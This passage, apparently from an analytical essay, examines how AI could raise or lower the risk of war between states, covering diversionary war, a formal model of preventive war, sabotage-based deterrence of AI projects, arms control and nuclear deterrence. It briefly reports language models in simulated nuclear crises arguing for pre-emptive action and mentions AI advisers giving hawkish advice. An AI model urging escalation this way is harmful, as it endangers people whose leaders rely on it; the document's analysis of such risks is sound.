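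Some leaders in trouble may become more careful. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in *Peace through Insecurity* (2003) that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. In a later book, they argued that a leader who expects a coup, followed by prison or death, has much less to lose by gambling on a war than one who expects to lose an election and retire. If they are right, mass unemployment would be less likely to cause a diversionary war in a secure democracy than in a dictatorship whose army was turning against its ruler.

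### Argentina and the Falklands

The textbook case is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims as the Malvinas. By early 1982, a military junta had ruled Argentina for six years and the economy was in trouble. On 30 March, thousands of people demonstrated against the government. Three days later, Argentine troops landed on the islands. Britain sent a fleet and retook them, and the junta collapsed. In *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (2006), Amy Oakes treats the invasion as diversionary but argues that unrest alone does not explain when leaders choose a foreign conflict.

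*Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) tests this account against documents that Argentina declassified in 2012, including secret testimony that junta members, military planners and ministers gave to an official inquiry soon after the defeat. The dates are the biggest problem for this account. The junta formally decided to prepare an invasion on 5 January, at least two months before the situation at home deteriorated, and several admirals dated the decision to late December. The junta had planned the landing for 15 May but brought it forward because a confrontation on South Georgia, another disputed island, had escalated.

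The junta also did not prepare to exploit the invasion at home. The head of intelligence, who would have run any propaganda campaign, learned of the plan on the night of the landing, and the economy minister heard the next morning. The junta had come close to war earlier, when it was popular. In December 1978, a few months after Argentina won the football World Cup, its navy set out to seize islands from Chile. A storm stopped the operation, and the Pope then mediated.

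Schenoni and colleagues think the junta invaded the Falklands in reaction to Argentina's decline relative to its neighbours. They draw on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people who feel they have lost something take risks they would otherwise refuse. The islands were a visible loss, and the few officers in charge had cut themselves off from civilian ministries, whose officials might have talked them out of invading.

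The dates are convincing, but the testimony should be treated with more caution. Officers who had just lost a war had good reason to deny that they had risked conscripts' lives for popularity. The need to keep a surprise attack secret could also explain why nobody told the propaganda staff. Domestic politics may also have mattered in a way unrelated to distracting the public. Some historians believe that General Leopoldo Galtieri agreed to the invasion in return for the navy's support in becoming president.

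Public opinion may also have mattered more after the landing than before it. Huge crowds celebrated in Buenos Aires, and withdrawing under British pressure would have humiliated the junta in front of them. A government's popularity can come to depend on continuing a conflict, even if it did not start the conflict as a diversion.

Fravel examined the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because both should be easy cases for the theory that leaders go to war to distract the public. He found little support in either and doubts that the theory explains much elsewhere. Two cases can't rule out that some leaders have fought for this reason. But if the best-known examples are this weak, it would be unwise to assume that unemployment caused by AI would drive leaders to start wars.

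### When neighbours get involved

Outsiders sometimes attack a country because it is in disorder. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, after the Iranian revolution had led to purges of the officer corps and ended the country's alliance with the United States. Saddam Hussein feared that the revolution would spread to Iraq's own Shia population. He also expected a quick victory over a weakened Iran, but the war lasted eight years.

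Such attacks are probably less common than wars that grow out of another country's civil war. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (2008) that countries with civil wars are much more likely to have military disputes with other states. They read accounts of individual disputes and found that most of the increase came from foreign governments helping one side, or from governments chasing rebels across a border. Few of the extra disputes were about unrelated matters, the kind one would expect if leaders were looking for a distraction or neighbours were taking advantage of a country's weakness.

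An AI transition would therefore have to cause serious internal fighting before international war became a major danger. That seems least likely in rich countries, several of which also have nuclear weapons or powerful allies to deter an invasion. The risk is greater in poorer countries that already have insurgencies. Two great powers could then back opposite sides in the same civil war, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Angola from 1975, though they did not fight each other directly there.

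### Rising powers that slow down

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that a rising power can become most dangerous when its growth slows. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he examines great powers since the late nineteenth century whose economies grew fast for years and then slowed sharply. Companies and workers that had counted on further growth put pressure on their governments, which often responded by suppressing dissent at home and using state power to secure markets and raw materials abroad. This pursuit of markets and materials brought them into conflict with rivals.

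Beckley's cases include the United States in the 1890s, which suffered a severe depression and then fought Spain in 1898, and Russia around 1900, whose push into Manchuria and Korea led to war with Japan in 1904. With so few great powers to study, it is hard to separate the effect of slow growth from other causes. For example, many Americans also supported Cuba's rebellion against Spain. And expansion does not always mean war, since a country can also look for customers through trade deals and foreign investment.

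AI's effect on the risk of war depends partly on whether a country's growth has slowed or another country has merely overtaken it. Suppose two economies of equal size both grow at 4% a year until AI raises one's growth to 8%. Ten years later, that economy will be about 46% larger than the other. But the second country is still growing as fast as before, so its companies and workers have no new reason to demand expansion. It may still fear the leader's growing strength, which is a motive for preventive war.

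If the leader's AI companies also take over the second country's export markets and cut its growth to 1%, the gap after ten years is about 95%. The second country then has both a slowdown at home and a rival that is pulling away, and Beckley's argument would apply most clearly to this combination. The leader could make the situation more or less dangerous, because a country that can buy AI services and sell its goods abroad has less reason to seize anything. A country shut out of both might conclude, as Japan's army did in the 1930s, that it needs an economic sphere of its own.

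The leading AI power could also become much richer while millions of its people lost their careers. Beckley's argument would not apply to it then, but its leaders could face unrest at home and have more money for the armed forces. The evidence on diversionary war suggests that this alone would seldom lead them to attack another country. It would be more worrying if the unrest brought to power a party that already had foreign ambitions.

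### Turning inward

Economic trouble can also make a country less aggressive. Japan's growth collapsed in the early 1990s and stayed low for decades, but Japan did not try to conquer its neighbours. It had an alliance with the United States, open export markets and a constitution that renounced war. After years of stagnation in the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev pulled Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, partly because the country could no longer afford its empire. Schenoni and colleagues accept that a declining state may scale back its ambitions instead of taking risks to restore its position.

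A government occupied with unemployment and protests has less money and attention for military action abroad, and its voters may want both spent at home. Turning inward is probably the more common response to a domestic crisis, but it does not always help keep the peace. During the Depression, the United States passed neutrality laws meant to keep it out of foreign wars, and Britain and France were slow to rearm, partly because money was short. As a result, Germany, Italy and Japan had less reason to fear that other countries would stop them.

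War could also follow if AI caused turmoil in a country that protects others. An American government struggling with mass unemployment might cut its forces abroad, or its rivals might assume that it would not fight for an ally. A rival could then attack a smaller country that the United States had promised to defend, even if AI had caused little unemployment in either the attacker or its target.

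## Shifts in national power and preventive war

If AI makes one state much stronger than another within a few years, the commitment problem could lead the weaker state to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. In a simplified version of Fearon and Powell's argument, a declining state will fight if the shift in power is larger than a specific threshold.

### When a declining state fights

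Suppose a rising state A and a declining state B share an income worth 1 this year and *N* over all later years together. B would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> now, but only with probability *p*<sub>2</sub> later. A war settles for good who gets the income, and it costs B an amount *c* and A an amount *d*. By fighting now, B can expect

*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *N*) − *c*.

If B waits, A can offer it the whole of this year's income, worth 1. Later, A will concede only as much as leaves it no worse off than fighting would. A could expect *N*(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) − *d* from a later war, so the most it would leave B is *Np*<sub>2</sub> + *d*. Even if A offers everything today, B therefore fights when

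*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 + *N*) − *c* > 1 + *Np*<sub>2</sub> + *d*,

which rearranges to

*N*(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) > (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *c* + *d*.

The left side is what B loses in later years because its chance of winning has fallen. On the right, 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> is the difference between A's offer for this year and what B could expect to win by force, and *c* + *d* is what A and B together save by not fighting.

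If the two states are evenly matched, so that *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, and war costs are 0.1 for each state, the right side of the inequality is 0.7. If *N* is 1, the left side can't exceed 0.5, so B never fights. If *N* is 10, B fights when *p*<sub>2</sub> is below 0.43. The table gives the *p*<sub>2</sub> threshold for other values.

| Weight of the future (*N*) | War costs total 0.2 | War costs total 2 | War costs total 10 |
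|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never fights | Never fights | Never fights |
| 10 | Fights if *p*<sub>2</sub> is below 0.43 | Below 0.25 | Never fights |
| 50 | Below 0.49 | Below 0.45 | Below 0.29 |

*N* depends on how long B expects A's advantage to last. If B expects to catch up in two years, only the losses in those two years count. If it expects never to catch up, *N* may be so large that even a small shift is worth fighting over. Two leaders who agree about how powerful AGI will be could therefore behave quite differently if they disagree about how long the winner's lead will last.

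High war costs restrain B. When *N* is 10 and the costs total 10, B stays at peace even if waiting will leave it with no chance of winning. The prospect of nuclear war probably restrains B more than the table indicates, because a country that loses its cities is also poorer in every later year, so the costs grow with *N*.

These thresholds assume that B later gets the best deal A would accept. If B expects A to demand more, B will fight over somewhat smaller shifts. With *N* at 10 and costs of 0.2, the threshold rises from 0.43 to 0.45.

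### Rising powers in the past

Power transition theory, proposed by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski in 1958, holds that a great-power war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant country. Many earlier writers had expected equal power to keep the peace, since neither side could be confident of winning. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using the major wars since the late nineteenth century. These wars broke out when one leading power was overtaking another, but about half of the overtakings happened without a war.

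Organski expected the rising challenger to start the war. In Fearon's account, the declining state has the better reason to attack, because the challenger will grow stronger without fighting if it waits. Applied to AI, Organski's account suggests that a state gaining power from the technology is more likely to start a war, while Fearon's suggests that a state falling behind is.

In every simulated nuclear crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that was built around a change in power, language models playing national leaders produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. Their training data presumably includes much of the theory of preventive war, so the result is little evidence about how governments behave.

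The best-known estimate comes from *Destined for War* (2017) by Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Allison listed 16 cases over the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Even if these were a random sample of such rivalries, the result would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 48% to 93%.

The listed rivalries between rising and ruling powers aren't a random sample. Historians are less likely to count a rivalry that stayed calm, which raises the apparent rate of war, as in Turchin's database of crises. Critics also dispute individual cases. Joseph Nye pointed out that German industry had overtaken Britain's well before 1914, and that Germany's fear of a rising Russia was one of the causes of the First World War. Japan is listed as a rising challenger to the United States in 1941, but its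 economy was only a fraction of the size of America's and was not about to overtake it. The two cases since 1945, the Cold War and Germany's growing influence in Europe after reunification, both ended without a war between the rivals.

Germany's fear of Russia fits the condition above better than it fits Allison's story of a rising power. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, reportedly told the foreign minister in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this reasoning influenced Germany's leaders that July. Those leaders also badly underestimated the losses the war would bring, and a state that thinks *c* is small will fight over shifts in power that it would otherwise accept.

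Leaders have considered other preventive wars and decided against them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, although the Soviet Union and China both went on to build large arsenals. Lists of wars leave out these decisions, which are closer to the AI case than most of the wars listed.

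### Attacking on suspicion

A state has good reason not to start an arms programme that it knows will provoke an attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro built on this point in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They argue that if a rival can see the programme and would attack to stop it, the threat normally deters the state from arming, and no war follows. War becomes more likely when the rival can't see clearly, because a state may arm in secret and the rival may attack a state that isn't arming. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified largely by weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

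The condition determines how suspicious B must be before it attacks. Suppose *N* is 10 and B's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.2 if A has an advanced AI project, but will stay at 0.5 if it doesn't. B would lose 10 × 0.3 = 3 if the project is real. With total war costs of 0.2, the right side of the condition is 0.7, so B attacks if it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that the project is real. With total war costs of 2, B must be at least 83% sure.

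AI capabilities are unusually hard to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that they cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of them are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about how it affects the balance of power. One of them might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks, so that both enter a crisis expecting to win.

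### Would anyone attack to stop AGI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which states might go to war over AGI. They think the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

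The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, but when comparing the two motives it refers to preventive "attacks" instead of preventive "war". The change is sensible because a state can hack or even bomb a data centre without starting a war.

The risk in this framework depends on what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different kinds of attack would work, what those attacks would cost, and how sure leaders are that a stronger rival would turn on them. According to passages from the revised version quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state. Those beliefs amount to a low *p*<sub>2</sub> and a high *N*.

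Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that researchers may make an attack more likely by persuading governments that AGI will transform the world. Leaving governments uninformed seems worse, though, because they might then discover the stakes during a crisis.

The condition suggests one reason why a state with a monopoly on AGI could be more dangerous than its rival. Suppose AGI gives the state a 0.9 chance of winning a war, which will fall once its rival also has AGI. With *N* at 10 and costs of 0.2, the right side of the condition is only 0.3, so the state will fight if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.03. In the even match, the fall had to exceed 0.07. The state with the monopoly also knows what AGI can do, while its rival would have to guess before attacking a stronger opponent.

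Shifts in power do not always lead to preventive war. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. A country facing a rival's AGI monopoly might not be able to retaliate in that way, but if it already had nuclear weapons, it would have a much stronger means of retaliation.

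Evidence that today's leaders hold the dangerous beliefs is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a lasting prize. Slogans are poor evidence of what a president would do in a crisis, but foreign governments read them and may take them seriously. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If the Chinese government thinks this way, it has little reason to attack.

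### Why racing could invite an attack

Some Americans want their government to race for superintelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended such a programme for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the proposal but argue that they count against it. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. But then China and Russia would also understand it, and would see an American project as a threat to their survival.

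They allow three exceptions: the rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves. The first contradicts the case for racing. Secrecy is unlikely on the scale required, and the United States can't be sure of beating a rival that expects to win.

The argument is valid, but it covers only the motive for attacking. The attack also has to work, with losses the attacker can bear. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might choose a limited attack, using hackers or conventional missiles, and hope that the war would stay small. Suppose a strike has an even chance of preventing the loss of 3 in the earlier example, which gives it an expected benefit of 1.5. If the attacker would lose 0.1 from the strike itself and 5 from an all-out war, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation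 is below 28%.

Israel made this kind of bet when it bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither attack led to a larger war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering a missile strike on the United States, or an American leader considering one on China, would have to assume a much higher chance of escalation.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This was not a preventive attack, since Iran was already fighting and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop AGI. But the bombing showed that data centres are easy to hit, particularly in small countries near an enemy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that they will attract more attention from states that want to harm a rival.

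According to press coverage, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, also raises the possibility of American strikes on Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first. Discussing such strikes is far from deciding to carry them out, but Chinese planners will still have noticed, and they may disperse their data centres or speed up their own work in response.

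### Six routes to a war

Preventive war is one of six routes to war considered in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND. RAND's summary lists the other five as new opportunities for a state that has become stronger, lower costs of aggression, upheaval at home that leads a government to seek a quarrel abroad, military AI that acts by accident, and AI advisers that give leaders bad or hawkish advice.

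They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight also help prevent war. This conclusion fits the weak evidence for diversionary war and how rarely great powers have fought each other since 1945.

Listing the routes separately can understate the danger, because several could operate at once. Suppose B's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and *N* is 10, so that it would lose 2 by waiting. If war costs 2 in total, the right side is 2.5 and B stays at peace. If drones and other automated weapons cut the cost to 1, the right side falls to 1.5 and B attacks. Neither the automated weapons nor the shift in power would have been enough alone. Upheaval could also combine with the other routes if it brought to power a leader who cared less about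 the costs of war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that states will interfere with each other's AI projects, and propose a system of deterrence based on that threat. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in model training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive.

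Their view rests partly on a prediction that a government facing a rival with vastly more powerful AI would act whether or not anyone had written a doctrine, so it is better for everyone to know the limits in advance. Debs and Monteiro's theory, in which a credible threat of attack can stop a programme that everyone can see, offers some support. Sabotage short of war also has a precedent. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran did not go to war in response.

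*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed the proposal for RAND, and Mazarr later summarised the paper's main objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of sites in the other's territory that matter for AI without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that thinks it can finish before being sabotaged has a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

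Mazarr adds that MAIM depends on gaining something by striking first, the reverse of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so striking first gained nothing.

This last objection is the strongest. A state can wait for an unmistakable event before it retaliates, but to carry out a threat of sabotage it must judge what a computer program will be able to do in six months. The objection about hundreds of targets is less certain, because it depends on how AI develops. If the decisive step needed only a handful of very large data centres, a rival could find them by satellite and might be able to disable them. Sabotage would still mostly just delay the project. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment programme but did not end it, and a year's delay helps the saboteur only if it can use the year to catch up or negotiate.

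### Whether a faster race is safer

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps fears a long period of guessing before AGI arrives. Debs and Monteiro's work supports her on the danger of states that can't see what their rivals are doing. Miles Brundage fears the haste of the race, and Powell's work supports him because a sudden shift in power leaves no time for the stronger side to compensate the weaker one.

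The disagreement is partly about whether shortening the race would raise the yearly risk of war enough to increase the total risk. If ten years of guessing carry a 1% chance of war each year, the total is nearly 10%. Cutting the ten years to three would reduce it to about 3%, if nothing else changed. But if the hurry raised the yearly chance to 4%, the three-year total would be more than 11%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good ones. The evidence about the race in 2026 favours Brundage, because the companies and governments involved have become faster without becoming much more open. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment, and a military programme would reveal even less.

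Kreps expects AGI, once it exists, to ease tensions by improving predictions and reducing misunderstandings. It might do so if both sides have it, but a state that has only heard about its rival's AGI will be no better informed than before.

Mueller's chapter in the same collection distinguishes what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Fearon argues there that AGI won't free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. But a leader who believes otherwise may still attack, and Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

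### How quickly AI turns into power

This argument depends on a large, rapid shift in power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that new technology usually causes one. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which takes decades, and that inventing it or dominating one new industry has mattered much less.

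In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake them because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Japan never did, and Ding thinks one reason is that American businesses of all kinds adopted computers faster than Japanese ones.

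If AI follows the same pattern, *p*<sub>2</sub> falls a little each year and a declining state has time to copy what works. Katzke and Futerman agree that gradual improvement would not give any state a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with their own projects. Espionage would help them, and if spies can erase a lead in a year, *N* is small. Clark also concludes from the RAND work that slow diffusion makes an attack less likely. The evidence on firms so far fits Ding's view, since most French firms that use generative AI have not yet seen productivity gains.

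Ding's cases concern economic power, but a state can sometimes gain military power from a new technology before it spreads through the economy. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power between states within weeks of its first test, before any industry used nuclear energy. An intelligence agency with one large data centre and a model that is very good at breaking into computers might gain a great deal even if the rest of the country had barely adopted AI. AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Firms had to rebuild factories around electric motors, but they can start using a new model on the day it comes out, even if using it well takes years.

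Mazarr expects even superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and a usable weapon. That seems right for medicine, factories and ships, but it is least convincing for cyberattacks, where the product is software and the attack can serve as the test. A preventive war over AI therefore seems more likely to start from fear of one military capability than from a GDP forecast.

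### If upheaval slows the leader

The country that leads in AI may also be the first to face displaced workers, budget cuts and angry voters. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that this disruption could cancel much of the leader's advantage. Ding describes a sprint to build advanced AI followed by a marathon to adopt it. Jackson adds that accidents, misuse and social upheaval weigh the runners down, so a country that starts later but has fewer of these problems could win.

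Suppose two countries begin with economies of equal size. The leader adopts AI at once and would grow at 6% a year, but strikes, accidents and emergency spending reduce this to 4%. The follower grows at 3% for three years while it watches, then adopts AI more carefully and grows at 5.5%. After ten years the follower's economy is about 7% larger. Without the disruption, the leader's economy would have been about 13% larger than the follower's. The example assumes a large loss for the leader, two percentage points of growth every year for a decade. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, and nobody has measured the cost of AI disruption for a whole country.

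Past upheaval has delayed the adoption of particular machines more than it has slowed whole economies. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought that the Swing riots kept threshing machines out of parts of southern England for years, but Britain remained the world's leading industrial country for decades afterwards. Opposition to data centres in the United States could similarly slow construction in some states and push it into others, or abroad.

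If unrest slows AI adoption in the leading country, its rivals should fear it less, because the shift in power becomes smaller and more gradual. Unrest might therefore raise the risk of civil conflict but could slightly reduce the risk of preventive war. It could also make the leading country afraid of being overtaken. An American government held back by voters and courts might expect China, which can suppress protests more easily, to adopt AI faster and pull ahead. The United States would then be the declining state, with a reason to act before it lost its large lead. In Burdette and Demelash's analysis, a state protecting a monopoly is the more likely attacker.

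### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways a state can avert attacks on its AI projects into three strategies. It can protect the projects so that an attack would probably fail, by hardening data centres, hiding them or building spare ones. It can deter attackers by threatening to retaliate. Or it can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or letting others see what it is doing. The threat to retaliate is the hardest to make credible, because many attacks would be deniable. If a training run fails or a leading engineer dies in an apparent accident, the victim may not know whom to punish, or whether there was an attack at all.

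RAND researchers have built two broader proposals on these ideas. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would add a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence on both sides, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

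Keeping up and being hard to hurt both raise *p*<sub>2</sub>, and a state that expects to be safe even in second place has little reason to fight. This is the most attractive feature of the two proposals because it does not depend on trust.

But they could also make an attack more likely. Dispersed and hidden data centres are harder to bomb but also harder to count, and Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that programmes a rival can't see are the ones that lead to war. Hardening takes years, and a rival considering an attack might carry it out before the work was finished. Building strong but visible data centres would avoid some of this risk, since inspectors or satellites could count them.

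Promises not to attack, or not to exploit a lead, are subject to the commitment problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make such a promise believable if it were about to get far ahead. A president could stake the country's reputation on the promise, but the gains from breaking it might far outweigh any damage to that reputation. The next president might not feel bound by the promise, and overwhelming power might even change what the same president wants.

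Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways to make it difficult for the United States to threaten another country's survival at all. Developers could train models to respect other states' sovereignty, or the government could require many officials to approve certain uses. More speculative ideas include giving rivals defensive technology. Steps like these would require sacrifices, and many Americans would object to giving up an advantage over China. Patell and Guest reply that the steps are meant to spare the United States a war.

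The promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. In the earlier example, B would lose 3 if A were unrestrained, and a war would cause total losses of 2. B will then hold back if it sees at least a 17% chance that A will keep its word. If a war would cause total losses of only 0.2, B needs to see at least about a 77% chance. Reassurance works best between countries that have a lot to lose from fighting, which describes the United States and China fairly well.

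### Agreeing on a pace

States could also agree to slow down. With *N* at 10 and war costs of 0.2, a fall in B's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2 in one step produces a loss of 3, far above the 0.7 at which B fights. If an agreement spread the same fall over five equal steps, B would lose 0.6 at each step and would accept compensation instead of fighting. B would still end up weaker, so its leaders would have to prefer a managed decline to the risks of war.

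Whether two countries would both keep to a slower pace depends on what they expect from racing. Suppose each values joint restraint at 3, a race by both at 1, and being left behind at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 1. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, they face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma.

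Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less confident about which game the two countries are playing. In their model, countries speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks are larger, but even then a country may race out of fear that the other will. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that shared dangers, such as misuse, could create the conditions for cooperation. Warnings that AGI is powerful could therefore give leaders a reason to race or attack, while warnings that it is also hard to control could give them a reason to negotiate.

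Trust would require some way of checking. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would stand apart from ordinary civilian AI. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, however, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of large markets.

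Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger for the AI of 2026, which is a general product that both militaries and businesses buy. Katzke and Futerman could still be right about a crash programme for superintelligence, if it needed far more computing power than any business could use. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could itself monitor arms control agreements, though each side would have to trust the system.

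Great powers have agreed to limit an arms build-up before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, and for more than a decade they largely avoided a race in the largest ships. Battleships took years to build and were easy to count. Even so, the navies put more effort into cruisers, which the treaty restricted less, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. Countries in an AI agreement could count each other's chips and data centres in much the same way. They would have more trouble monitoring better algorithms, which let a country get more out of the chips it already has and are not visible to satellites.

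## Routes to nuclear use

If rival states can't agree on a pace for AI, one that falls behind may still have nuclear weapons. It could threaten to use them in a confrontation with the leading state, which could then escalate out of control. Nuclear weapons could also be used if authority broke down inside a nuclear-armed state and rebels, plotters or thieves got hold of one.

### Why weak states can be safe

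For most of history, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could destroy the cities behind it. Nuclear missiles can destroy those cities on the first day of a war. A state has second-strike capability if it could still destroy them after absorbing a nuclear attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that such a state is extremely hard to conquer, however poor it is. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and 7% as many as the United States, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Now an invasion would be too dangerous, and the United States hasn't forced it to disarm despite having thousands more warheads.

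AGI could therefore make a country much richer and its army much better without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, this removes much of the motive for preventive war, because a state whose nuclear weapons deter invasion has less to fear from falling behind.

*Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent criticism of this theory, traces the idea to the economist Jacob Viner, who speculated in November 1945 that the prospect of nuclear strikes might make leaders determined to avoid war. Later scholars concluded that nuclear powers would feel more secure and have little reason for arms races. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race for decades after each could destroy the other. Either their leaders didn't understand how secure they were, or they thought they could lose that security.

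Fearon compares older contests between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and contests between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose backing down is worth 0, winning the dispute is worth *V*, and a nuclear war is worth −*C*. A state that stands firm faces a chance *r* of nuclear war and otherwise wins. Standing firm is better than backing down if (1 − *r*)*V* > *rC*, or equivalently if *r* < *V*/(*V* + *C*).

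If *C* is 100 and the dispute is worth 5 to the richer state, that state will accept a risk of up to 4.8%. If the dispute is worth 25 to the poorer state, perhaps because its independence is at stake, it will accept up to 20%. At a risk of 10%, the richer state should give way, even if it has a far stronger army.

This is reassuring when one side clearly cares more, but both sides may care a great deal about AI. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), policymakers tend to see the AI race as all or nothing and to fear that a country that falls behind may never catch up. If both states value winning at 25, both will accept a risk of up to 20%, and as each raises the risk, they could end up in a war that neither wanted.

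As Fearon accepts, AGI could also help a state seize land that its rival doesn't consider vital. But the attacker might misjudge what its rival considers vital and set off a nuclear crisis. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a split between scholars who see very little danger of nuclear use in such crises and those who think escalation is quite plausible.

### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

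To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either.

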